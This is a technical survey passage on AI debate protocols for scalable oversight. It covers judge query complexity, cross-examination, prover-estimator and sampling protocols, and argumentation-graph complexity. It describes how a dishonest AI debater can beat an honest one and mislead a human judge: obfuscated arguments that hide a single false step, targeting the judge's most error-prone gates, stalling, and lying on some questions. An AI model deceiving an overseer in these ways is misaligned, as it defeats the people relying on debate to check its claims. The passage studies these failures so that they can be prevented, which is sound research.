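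The main tool is cross-examination. Suppose we compute $f$ with a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice, who argues that the output is 0, writes down a value for every gate. Bob names one gate whose value he claims does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, then its claimed value and the values of its two inputs, and checks only that gate. If the true output is 1, Alice must have made a mistake at some gate, because otherwise her output would be correct. If Alice was honest, any gate Bob names passes the check.

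Naming one of $s$ gates takes $\log_2 s$ bits, so the judge reads $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, which is 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. The method doesn't help with tiny problems. A circuit for "$x_1$ and $x_2$, or $x_3$ and $x_4$" has three gates, so the judge would read five bits, one more than the whole input.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare cross-examination with a protocol that follows a single path through the circuit, starting at the output. If a gate computes "and", Alice, who says its value is 0, points to an input that she says is 0. If it computes "or", Bob, who says its value is 1, points to an input that he says is 1. They continue down to one bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The judge reads the whole path and that bit, so the number of bits read is the circuit's depth plus one. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads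 1,001 bits, compared with 23 in cross-examination. But the debaters write only 1,000 bits in the single-path protocol, while Alice writes a million in cross-examination.

Cross-examination also applies to argument graphs, and even to the computation that evaluates them. By a rough count, a circuit that takes as input whether each of 40 arguments attacks each of the others, and computes the grounded extension round by round, needs about 250,000 gates. The judge would therefore read 21 bits. Each gate can take at most one attack as a direct input, so the judge would decide at most one question about whether one argument attacks another. Someone has to decide all 1,560 such questions to write down the graph for a program.

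### Which problems need only logarithmically many bits

The central theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that a function's debate query complexity grows no faster than a multiple of $\log n$ exactly when the function is in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the input.

The proof that the judge needs to read only a few bits for every such problem starts with an ordinary debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide by reading everything. It then adds a stage in which Alice writes out every step by which that judge would have reached a verdict, Bob points to one step, and the real judge checks only that step. A computation with polynomially many steps has step numbers of logarithmic length, so the judge reads logarithmically many bits.

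The other direction relies on the limited number of positions the judge can read. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, can read at most about $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible debates. If $\ell$ is $a \log_2 n$, that is $n^a$ positions. The debaters can skip any round that the judge never reads. This takes some proof because later statements may depend on the skipped round, but an honest debater can imagine any reply the opponent might have made in it and continue from there. The shortened debate has polynomial length, and the judge's rule fits in a table of polynomial size, which serves as the hint.

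The same counting gives a lower bound. If every bit of the input can affect the answer, the judge's rule must be able to reach all $n$ of them, so it must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. But 20 is the minimum, and the number their protocol needs depends on the problem. If the original judge's computation takes $n^3$ gates, the formula gives about 63 bits for that input, which is still very little reading.

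Nobody can currently show that any problem in NP requires the judge to read much more than the minimum number of bits. A proof that such a problem needs $\log_2 n + 6$ bits would imply that it needs circuits with at least $8n$ gates, and the best bound of this kind that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about $5n$. Letting the judge flip coins doesn't help much. They also prove that a judge who may err up to a third of the time still needs at least $\log_2 n - 3$ bits when every input bit matters.

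This is consistent with the 1995 result of Condon and colleagues, who showed that a judge with random coins can decide every problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. Their count leaves out the input, which the judge may read in full. Their judge can also be wrong up to half the time when the true answer is "no", although ten independent checks of the same transcript bring that below one in a thousand.

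Their debaters also have to encode statements in an error-correcting code, which spreads every piece of information over many bits so that a few random samples reveal any serious cheating. One debater then adds a proof that the original judge would have agreed. A program can check such a transcript, but a person could not read it. A person could do the judge's last step in the 2026 protocol, so that protocol is the more useful of the two results for human oversight, even though it needs more bits.

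### What the number of bits leaves out

Debate query complexity does not limit the length of the transcript. Alice's million gate values take up 125 kilobytes, which a machine can handle easily. Length may matter more for arguments in English, because the judge has to understand the disputed step. A gate's meaning is fixed and known in advance, so three bits are enough to check it. But whether one English sentence follows from two others can depend on a definition given fifty pages earlier, which a judge who looks only at the disputed step will miss.

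The theorems also assume that the judge never makes a mistake. The judge checks only one step, but the opponent chooses it, so the judge's accuracy on the most confusing step matters more than average accuracy. Suppose a judge would misjudge one gate in 10,000. If the gate were chosen at random, the judge would almost never err. But a circuit with a million gates has about 100 that this judge gets wrong, and a dishonest Bob who knows which they are can defeat an honest Alice every time by pointing to one of them.

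Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a majority vote among judges. If three judges each err 5% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. Voting does not correct a mistake that most people share, and Irving and colleagues worry in particular about people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion.

Counting the judge's decisions also leaves out the debaters' work. In the protocol for skeptical acceptance, the judge decides on at most two attacks, whether the graph has 13 arguments or 601. If Bob is right, he can win only by finding a preferred extension that omits the argument, among as many as $2^{100}$ candidates in the larger graph. If Alice is right, she has to enlarge whatever admissible set Bob names. In the circuit for 40 arguments, both have to know how the judge would decide all 1,560 questions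 about attacks, since either might need any of the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power and list limited debaters as an open problem. Limited debaters may face obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can efficiently find the flaw, so Bob may know that Alice is wrong without being able to identify the faulty step.

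## The case that a single path shifts the cost to the debaters

A judge who reads one path does very little work, but the verdict depends on the quality of that path, which the debaters choose. The debaters therefore have the hard task of finding the line of replies that decides the question. If the honest debater can't find it, the judge will read an easy path and name the wrong winner.

In the protocol for skeptical acceptance, Alice claims that an argument belongs to every preferred extension, and Bob looks for a counterexample. If Alice is right, she needs one search, of the kind a SAT solver does, to enlarge the set Bob names so that it includes the argument. If Bob is right, his search is harder. He may have to consider exponentially many sets, and for each one he needs an NP search to check that no enlargement contains the argument. Bob therefore takes on the second-level problem that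 the judge would have faced alone.

A debater who can't find a counterexample may still know that one exists, and so know that Alice is wrong. The judge then misses something a debater knows, which is a real loss, unlike failing to extract knowledge that neither debater has. For example, let $N$ be the product of two large primes. A program can write "two numbers greater than 1 multiply to $N$" as a formula and translate it into an argument graph, in which $\varphi$ means that $N$ has such factors and $\bar{\varphi}$ means that it has none. This graph has no odd-length cycles, so its preferred extensions are its stable ones, and $\bar{\varphi}$ belongs to all of them exactly when $N$ is prime.

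Suppose Alice claims that it does. Bob can run a quick test that shows $N$ is not prime without finding its factors, so he knows she is wrong. But to win the debate he has to name a set, and any winning set would reveal the factors. Nobody has published a fast method for finding them. Alice therefore wins with a claim that both debaters know is false.

### Obfuscated arguments

The same thing happened in debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics than they did. Judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous word early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them.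 The new rules let the opponent ask the debater's teammate about the word. The teammate had seen the debate only up to that point, so the debater and teammate had to agree on a meaning in advance.

No rule stopped obfuscated arguments. In these, the dishonest debater argues for a false answer in many steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know that the answer is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

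Building such an argument takes no special insight. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then asserts both the subclaim and that it implies the answer, and defends each of the two in the same way. Barnes and Christiano show with a small example in logic why this hides the flaw. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement $F$, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are statements that nobody present can check. An arrow means "implies", and an implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. The debater starts with $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$, and splits each of them in two:

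| What is in fact true | The only false claim among the four |
|---|---|
| $A$ false, $B$ true | $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ false, $B$ false | $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ true | $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ false | $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be it. Every further round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false, so after 20 rounds there is one false claim among 1,048,576. An honest opponent who is certain that $F$ is false can only pick a claim at random.

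The judge can't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about their physics problems, two of the argument trees had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree expanded, and an error in any of many claims could have invalidated the conclusion. The two debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most a few points, such as nearly 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

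In the case of a number with unknown factors, the honest debater could point out that finding the flaw is known to be hard, so a failure to find one proves little. In physics, an expert may distrust an argument only because experience suggests that a clean solution wouldn't look like that, and a lay judge can't check that intuition. Methods that rely on debate depend on whether a debater who sees that an argument is suspicious can convince the judge of it. The experiments don't settle how often debaters fail to do so. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

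They conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debater could have verified in full. With polynomial-time debaters, debate falls from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems for which there is a polynomial-length argument that a fast randomized checker can verify. They think a judge could still trust two kinds of argument. One is short enough that a random search would find any flaw. The other is so robust that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols develop both ideas.

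### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require Alice to write out her entire argument for cross-examination. The paper's main addition is a bound on the honest debater's work. If the computation takes $T$ steps, an honest debater on either side can always win with about $T \log T$ steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Bob finds a flaw by running the computation himself, comparing the result with Alice's line by line, and naming the first line that differs.

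The judge can then handle an argument with a million claims, provided that Alice writes them all down and Bob can predict how a judge would decide each one. The same is true of computing a grounded extension. But an exhaustive search for a counterexample to skeptical acceptance may have more steps than anyone can write down, in which case the protocol doesn't help.

The guarantee also covers problems in NP, such as credulous acceptance, but the honest debater, Alice, receives the witness as an input. Once she has an admissible set that contains the argument, both sides can debate it with little computation. The bound does not include the work of finding that set.

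Brown-Cohen and colleagues also solve a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open, in which Alice picks lucky outcomes for one random event after another. For each event, Alice states a probability. Separate copies of the two debaters, neither of which can see the other's answer, then each give a number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers, drops any whole part, and counts the event as having happened if the result is no greater than the stated probability. If Alice states 0.75 and the copies give 0.62 and 0.51, the sum is 1.13, which becomes 0.13, so the event happens. As long as one debater picks at random, the other can't steer the result.

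This lets the protocol handle disagreement among human judges. In the paper's example, a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, excluding studies with clear flaws. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

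This version also assumes that small changes in the judgments don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. If shifting the probability of every judgment by $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by at most $K\delta$, then the number of human judgments grows with $K^2$ and not with the length of the argument. That number can still be large. With the constants in the proof and $K = 1$, the judge would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The authors don't offer this as a practical figure, and a tighter analysis could presumably lower it. They also leave open what happens if human judges are reliably wrong on some questions.

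The approach removes the main attraction of debate, which was that debaters could explore a huge tree while writing down almost none of it.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes another protocol, which keeps the tree but changes Bob's job. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

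Alice earns points when Bob contradicts himself in the direction she predicted. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9, and Alice says this is too high. She splits the claim into parts, and Bob's probabilities for the parts imply a probability of only 0.5 for the claim. She earns 0.4 times the stake for that round. If she had said "too low", she would have lost the same amount. In the last round, the human judgment replaces Bob's new estimate. Stakes grow every round, so a debater who is eventually caught loses more than they could have won in all the earlier rounds.

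Now suppose Alice claims that a number has no factors, and splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals. Bob knows that one contains a factor but not which one. He answers that each interval is 90% likely to be empty and that they are certainly not all empty. Alice will probably choose an empty interval, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she divides that interval into ten, he will be off by about 0.01. She gains almost nothing, and Bob never has to find the factor.

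A dishonest Bob can treat an honest argument the same way. If ten subclaims are all true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can call the conclusion false while giving each subclaim a probability of 90%, and again he is off by only 0.1 on each. The protocol therefore protects honest debaters only if their arguments are stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being overturned whenever each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance. A conclusion that needs all of its $q$ subclaims has $\rho = q$. A conclusion that follows if most studies support it has $\rho = 4$ when two thirds of them do.

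Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game:

- If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is $\rho$-stable at every step, she can secure an expected score of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate of depth $d$, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average score to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob's strategy needs a limited number of calls to Alice's own.

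Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is unstable, but instability doesn't help her defend a false answer. This is the safer way for the protocol to fail. The stability requirement still rules out many arguments, including most mathematical proofs, which the authors suggest having a computer check instead.

The second result has further limits. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to keep adapting Bob to Alice's current strategy. The guarantee is an average over many questions, and Alice may lie successfully on some of them. The bound on Bob's work also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, which is 512 for three subclaims but about $10^{89}$ for 99, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an argument that weighs 99 studies at once.

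The proof also gives no practical way to find Bob's strategy. It builds the strategy step by step from the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain, and the paper acknowledges that this procedure cannot be run. The proof shows only that a small enough strategy exists. Whether ordinary training would find it is an empirical question. The main theorem in the original preprint also contained an error, caused by how the preprint defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects it.

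### Checking paths at random

Three researchers found and fixed that error, then designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. Li and colleagues drop the probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, combines the answers. If Bob objects that the conclusion is too sensitive to the individual answers, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and they continue from there.

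Their example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50, and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are lies. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and catches a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. Sixteen independent picks would catch her more than 99% of the time. If she instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single lie means there is no majority, and Bob can be sure of finding it only by checking all 50.

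| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Lies she needs if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Sensitivity $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which the authors show is the same thing as the stability parameter. To compute it, Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \geq 0$ such that every set of lies that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Among all such weightings he takes the one with the smallest total:

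$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \text{ for every set } B \text{ that would reverse the conclusion.}$$

He then picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her lies form one of the sets $B$, so he picks a lie with probability at least $1/\rho$. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

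If the rules allow a sensitivity of at most 4, Alice has to claim at least 66 papers. If only 60 papers support the claim, she loses with this argument, even though the claim is true and she can answer every question about it. She would have to find a less sensitive argument. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because an argument deserves suspicion if it rests on many fuzzy human judgments and any one of them could overturn it. That seems right for empirical evidence but less so for a contract, where one bad clause among a hundred good ones can be what a judge needs to know about.

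The savings come from the depth of the debate. Suppose each paper's support for the claim depends on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more. The tree then has $q = 99$ branches at each of $d = 3$ levels, and $q^d = 970{,}299$ final claims. If the sensitivity is at most $\rho = 4$ at every level, a lie at the top leads Bob to a false subclaim with probability at least $1/4$ at each level, and so to a false final claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d = 1/64$.

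But this means a dishonest Alice could survive a single run of the debate 63 times out of 64. One path is nearly worthless as evidence, so the protocol has to run repeatedly. The chance of catching her is about 63% after 64 runs and reaches 99% after 293. In general, a question of length $n$ needs on the order of $\rho^d \log n$ runs. The judge now reads a sample of a few hundred paths instead of the one path that decides the question, and trusts the conclusion for the same reason one trusts a survey.

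Bob therefore has less to do than in the proposal of Irving and colleagues, where he has to know which of Alice's subclaims is false. Here he solves a small optimisation problem and makes random choices, which an ordinary program could do. In exchange, the guarantee is much stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice's work is also modest, since she has to answer only the $3 \times 99 = 297$ subclaims that come up in one run of the example.

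The guarantee assumes that the human judgment at the end of each path is correct. Suppose judges err 1% of the time and Alice loses if even one run goes against her. An honest Alice would then lose about 95% of the time over 293 runs. One could compare loss rates instead, but an honest debater would lose 1% of runs, and a dishonest one might lose only slightly more. Telling them apart would take far more than 293 runs, or much more careful judges.

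An argument's sensitivity also shows which debate graphs this can help with. In Dung's framework, a claim stands only if every argument that attacks it falls. A claim with ten attackers has a sensitivity of 10 when it stands, because any one of them would defeat it by standing. A claim that falls has a sensitivity of 1, because Alice only has to name one attacker that stands.

In the earlier example of a debate with eight statements and ten possible replies at each turn, suppose Alice's opening claim is false because of a single line of replies. If Bob chooses his four replies at random, he finds that line with probability $1/10^4$. He would need on the order of 10,000 runs, as many as there are lines in a complete strategy for Alice. Sampling needs few runs when a conclusion rests on many partly redundant pieces of evidence, but when every objection has to be answered, it saves no work over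 checking Alice's whole strategy. A good Bob therefore has to know which replies expose the false claim.

### Why sampling can't do much better

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can beat theirs by much without some new assumption. Their proof covers a checker that sees Alice's whole tree, has an honest Bob as a helper, can question Alice without limit, and can ask for human judgments one at a time, choosing each based on the earlier answers. If every step of the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, a checker that asks for $m$ judgments can tell a true conclusion from some false one with an advantage of at most $m/\rho^d$. To be right 99% of the time in either case, it needs at least $0.98\,\rho^d$ judgments, or 63 in the example with $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$.

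The main idea of the proof is that a checker that can ask only a few questions must leave some decisive set of claims mostly unexamined. In the case of 50 papers out of 99, if the checker looks at ten of the 50, then whatever rule it uses, there is at least one paper it looks at no more than 20% of the time. If that paper is the false one, then at least 80% of the time the checker sees exactly what it would have seen if Alice were honest. The general proof finds such a set at every level of the tree and combines these sets.

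The lower bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which one human judgment can settle an argument of any length, because the bound counts Bob's own consultations of human judgment as well as the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate the judge asks for a human judgment only once, but Bob has predicted how people would judge every step, which for the tree in the example means up to 970,299 predictions.

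The bound also treats human judgment as a black box. The checker can query how a person would judge a particular claim, but it has no access to the process that produces the answer, so it can't use one judgment to predict another. Real debaters may be able to make such predictions. For example, a debater that has learned that papers from a certain laboratory tend to be unreliable can check those papers first. The strongest classical results about interactive proofs rely on being able to inspect the program, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could treat human judgment that way. They leave open whether some weaker assumption would be enough.

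Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show how much such assumptions can help, even without a second debater. They object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. In their setting, a single AI system tries to convince a checker. Other researchers had proved that no method of this type works for every computation that relies on black-box judgments, because when the result depends on every judgment being right, the checker has to verify them all.

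Their solution again relies on robustness. Suppose the conclusion would hold even if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgments were wrong. The AI system first fixes all its answers with a cryptographic code so that it can't change them later. It then proves that these answers lead to its conclusion and reveals a few that the checker picks at random. Revealing $1/\varepsilon$ answers is enough, up to a constant factor. In the example of the 66 papers, the majority would hold despite 16 wrong judgments out of 99, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.16. This version is secure against cheaters that run in polynomial time.

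If judgments follow a polynomial of low degree, a single random check is enough, even for a conclusion that depends on every judgment, because a wrong set of answers would differ from the right one almost everywhere. An encoded database can have this property, but there is no reason to think that human judgment does. The robust case is the useful one for human judgments, and there the second debater seems to add little to random checking.

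### Debates that are too short

So far, the honest debater's problem has been to find the decisive path. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study debaters who know everything but can say only a limited amount. In their model, a list of features describes the world, and the answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, and then the debaters take turns revealing one feature each for $N$ rounds. They can't lie about the features because the judge could check. The judge updates on each feature by the laws of probability but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. A debater scores better the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief.

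If the question depends on at most $N$ features, the true answer wins because either debater can reveal all of them alone, but with $N + 1$ features the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that lead to this failure.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose the claim is that ten features are all true, each was equally likely to be true or false, and all ten are true. With five rounds, the honest debater reveals five of them, while the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant features. The judge then gives the claim a probability of $1/2^5$, or about 3%. Both debaters can foresee this, so their best answer is 3%, although the truth is 100%.

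Other questions are unstable, such as whether an odd number of the ten features are true. If each feature is equally likely to be true or false, the judge's belief stays at 50% until the last one is revealed. If each has only a 1% chance of being true and all ten happen to be true, the judge's belief starts at 9%, jumps to 92% after the first revelation, and falls to 7% after the second. The judge stays confident throughout but keeps reversing, so the debater who speaks last wins.

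The third kind allows stalling. The dishonest debater points out an unlikely fact that would be fatal to the honest debater's case unless a second unlikely fact also holds. The second fact does hold, but the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal it, and will run out of turns if there are enough such objections. More elaborate objections can take several turns to answer for each turn it takes to raise them, as also happens in arguments between people.

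These questions, like the ones on which random sampling fails, have high sensitivity. The claim that all ten features are true and the claim that an odd number of them are true both have a sensitivity of 10 in such a world, because changing any single feature reverses the answer. A debate about such questions has to be long or run many times, even if the debaters know everything.

Debate organizers can test for some of these failures by swapping the order of the speakers. If whichever of two well-trained debaters speaks last does better, the debate is probably not tracking the truth, and in the model the error is at least half the advantage that the order could give. The test can miss some failures, since the unfair question about ten true features may give the same wrong answer in either order.

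Short debates do better when the evidence consists of independent pieces, as when a buyer weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each piece then shifts the judge's log odds by a fixed amount, regardless of order. Each debater leads with its strongest evidence, so the judge can stop once the losing side couldn't catch up even if all its remaining points were as strong as its latest one. The judge's final log odds are then off by the difference between the evidence each side had left.

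Debates also do well when the features differ sharply in importance. If each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, and each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, the error after $N$ rounds is at most $1/2^{\lfloor\sqrt{N}\rfloor}$. This bound is about 3% after 25 rounds and 0.1% after 100, even if the answer depends on infinitely many features.

The main reason to expect short debates to work is that a debater can make a broad claim, such as "all ten are true", and wait for the opponent to point to an exception. Debaters in the model can't do this, because they can reveal only single features. Allowing it would make the unfair question easy, since an opponent who challenged a feature would lose as soon as the judge looked at it. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this omission and consider commitment to such high-level claims critical to the success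 of debate. Because the model leaves out this move, their limits on length are probably too pessimistic for debates in ordinary language. But their assumption that both debaters know every feature is too optimistic, because an opponent who can't find the exception can't point to it.

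## Whether debate graphs have the structure that makes them hard

A judge needs debaters to pick out a single path only if the whole graph is too hard to evaluate. The hardness theorems show that some graphs are too hard, but not that debates produce such graphs. Every graph in the NP-hardness proofs has many cycles, which are chains of attacks that lead back to the argument where they started. Two arguments that attack each other form a cycle of length two. Graphs without cycles are easy to evaluate, and graphs with few cycles usually are too.

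### Why cycles matter

On a finite graph without cycles, the round-by-round grounded procedure decides every argument. If it stopped with some arguments undecided, each would have an undecided attacker, because the procedure rules out any argument with an accepted attacker and accepts any argument whose attackers are all ruled out. That attacker would have an undecided attacker too, and so on backwards. Since the graph is finite, this chain would eventually repeat an argument and form a cycle, which the graph doesn't have. *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) uses the same reasoning to prove that finite acyclic frameworks are well-founded, Dung's term for graphs with no endless backward chain of attackers.

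The grounded extension then attacks everything outside it, so it is stable. Every complete extension contains the grounded one, and adding any other argument would create an internal attack. So there is exactly one complete extension, which is also the only preferred and the only stable one. Dvořák and Dunne extend this to ideal, semi-stable and stage semantics. On such a graph, it makes no difference which of these semantics the judge chooses, or whether the judge asks for credulous or skeptical acceptance.

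A graph whose cycles all have odd length has only one preferred extension, the grounded extension. To see why, suppose that a preferred extension $E$ contains an argument outside the grounded extension. That argument has an undecided attacker, which some member of $E$ must attack. This member also lies outside the grounded extension, so it has an undecided attacker too. Repeating this step gives a backwards walk that alternates between members of $E$ and arguments outside $E$. When the walk first returns to an argument it has already visited, it must have taken an even number of steps since its earlier visit, because no argument is both in $E$ and outside it. The graph therefore has an even cycle, which contradicts the assumption that all its cycles are odd.

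An odd cycle therefore leaves arguments undecided but gives the judge no choice to make. Choices come from even cycles, and a choice made there can affect an odd cycle. In an example from *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014), $A$ and $B$ attack each other, $B$ attacks $C$, and there is an odd cycle in which $C$ attacks $D$, $D$ attacks $F$, and $F$ attacks $C$. Choosing $A$ leaves the odd cycle undecided. Choosing $B$ defeats $C$, which breaks the cycle and makes $D$ acceptable. The preferred extensions are therefore $\{A\}$ and $\{B, D\}$.

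### Debates in which statements attack only earlier ones

Many debates have no cycles because of the order of speaking. If each statement may attack only earlier ones, no chain of attacks can return to its start. A program can then go through the transcript once, from last statement to first, and accept each statement that no accepted statement attacks. For forty statements, it has at most 780 attacks to check. For this reason, a written transcript of the game that Irving and colleagues propose is easy to evaluate.

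Such a graph can still look unmanageable to someone who reads it path by path. Take 20 layers of two arguments, in which both arguments in each layer attack both arguments in the layer above. This gives 40 arguments and 76 attacks. The program accepts the two arguments at the bottom, rules out the two above them, and alternates in this way up to the top layer, which it rules out. It looks at each attack once. A reader who starts from one top argument has two choices at each of 19 steps, so there are $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ paths to read. Written out as a tree, the replies to that argument fill more than a million nodes.

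In this example every path gives the right verdict because all the paths have the same length. This changes if we add an unattacked argument that attacks one of the two at the bottom. The other bottom argument still defeats the layer above, so the top layer is still defeated. But half of the paths now pass through the defeated bottom argument and are one step longer. Any of these paths, read alone, would make the top argument appear to stand. The program has one more attack to check, but a judge who reads one path depends on a debater to choose the undefeated argument at the bottom.

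### Where cycles come from

Contradictory claims count against each other whichever comes first. Under the rule that statements attack only earlier ones, the judge records only the later attack, so the later speaker wins every direct contradiction. In the dispute about Richard Nixon, the Quaker argument would win only if it came second. Recording both attacks is fairer, but it creates a cycle.

Merging duplicates also creates cycles. Suppose Bob attacks Alice's claim X with Y, Alice answers with Z, and Bob repeats Y. If the judge treats these as four separate statements, nothing answers the repeated Y, so it defeats Z, the first Y stands, X falls, and Bob wins by repeating himself. If the judge treats both copies of Y as one argument, Y and Z attack each other, and the grounded procedure leaves X, Y and Z undecided. Conversely, *Attacker and Defender Counting Approach for Abstract Argumentation*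 (2015) points out that a graph with a cycle unfolds into an infinite tree of disputes, because both sides can keep repeating their counterarguments.

With several parties, cycles can be longer. Suppose three parties each propose a plan, and one plan defeats another if it is better on two of three criteria, such as cost, speed and safety. The first plan can then defeat the second, the second the third, and the third the first. Parties can also attack too freely. Sadowski and Chudziak once had three model instances all attack one another's proposals, and they warn that attacks must be selective or the system ends in trivial mutual conflict.

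Arguments about a source's reliability can create cycles because they apply to everything the source says, including later statements. If two witnesses each testify that the other is lying, their testimonies form a cycle no matter who speaks first.

### Two consistent sides

Cycles add little difficulty if the graph is bipartite, meaning that the debate has two sides and neither attacks its own arguments. To find which of Alice's arguments are credulously accepted, a program starts with all of them and repeatedly removes any argument with an attacker that no remaining argument attacks. When no more can be removed, the remaining arguments form the largest admissible set on her side, which contains every argument of hers that belongs to any admissible set. The program then does the same for Bob. Because the graph has no odd cycles, every preferred extension is stable, so for each argument it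 contains either that argument or one of its attackers. An argument is therefore skeptically accepted exactly when none of its attackers is credulously accepted.

The medical debate about drugs D1 and D2 has this form, even though it contains two mutual attacks. One side recommends D1 and holds that the trial's evidence is insufficient, while the other recommends D2 and holds that the evidence is sufficient. Each side can answer every attack with its own arguments, so all four arguments are credulously accepted.

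This method doesn't show the judge which of Alice's arguments are compatible with which of Bob's. Dvořák and Dunne report that deciding whether two arguments appear together in an extension is NP-hard even here. They also report that when the arguments divide into three or more consistent sides, deciding acceptance is no easier than on general graphs.

Adding a single argument to a two-sided (bipartite) graph can make acceptance hard, as Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) prove in *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation*. Their proof uses formulas in which each clause contains either only plain variables or only negated ones. Satisfiability is still NP-complete for these formulas. In the standard translation of such a formula, one side consists of the "true" answers and the objections that "false" answers defeat. The other side consists of the "false" answers and the objections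 that "true" answers defeat. Every attack crosses between the sides, except that objections from both sides attack the added argument, $\varphi$. In a debate, $\varphi$ could be a compromise that both sides reject.

| Type of graph | In some preferred extension? | In every preferred extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Any graph | NP-complete | $\Pi_2^P$-complete |
| No cycles | P-complete | P-complete |
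| No even cycles | P-complete | P-complete |
| Two consistent sides | P-complete | P-complete |
| Every attack is mutual | in L | in L |
| No odd cycles | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| One argument away from two consistent sides | NP-complete | coNP-hard |

### Graphs that are nearly acyclic

Ordyniak and Szeider doubted that frameworks from real applications would fall into one of the easy classes, but thought they might be close to one. Being close to the acyclic class helps, but being close to the two-sided class doesn't, as the last row of the table shows.

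Suppose that deleting $k$ arguments would remove every cycle. A program doesn't delete them, but tries every way of labelling them as accepted, rejected or undecided, which gives $3^k$ combinations. For each combination it works out the labels of the other arguments:

- An argument with an accepted attacker is rejected.
- An argument whose attackers are all rejected is accepted.
- An argument with at least one undecided attacker and no accepted ones is undecided.

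Because the rest of the graph has no cycles, these rules determine the status of every remaining argument. The program then checks whether the accepted arguments form a complete extension and discards them if not. The largest remaining sets are the preferred extensions. For $k = 5$ there are 243 combinations, each quick to check. The program can use the same list to answer both credulous and skeptical questions, so skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics takes little more computation than the others.

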